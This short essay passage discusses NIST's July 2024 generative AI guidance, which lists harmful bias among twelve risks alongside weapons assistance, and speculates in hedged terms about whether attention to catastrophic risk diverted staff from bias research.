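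The National Institute of Standards and Technology's July 2024 guidance on generative AI listed harmful bias among twelve risks, along with help in making chemical and biological weapons, so attention to catastrophic risks did not push bias out of the document. It might still have taken staff away from studying bias in hiring or lending software, as smallpox clinics took nurses away from tuberculosis work. Nobody seems to have counted the hours, though the institute's staff could probably say how many there were.
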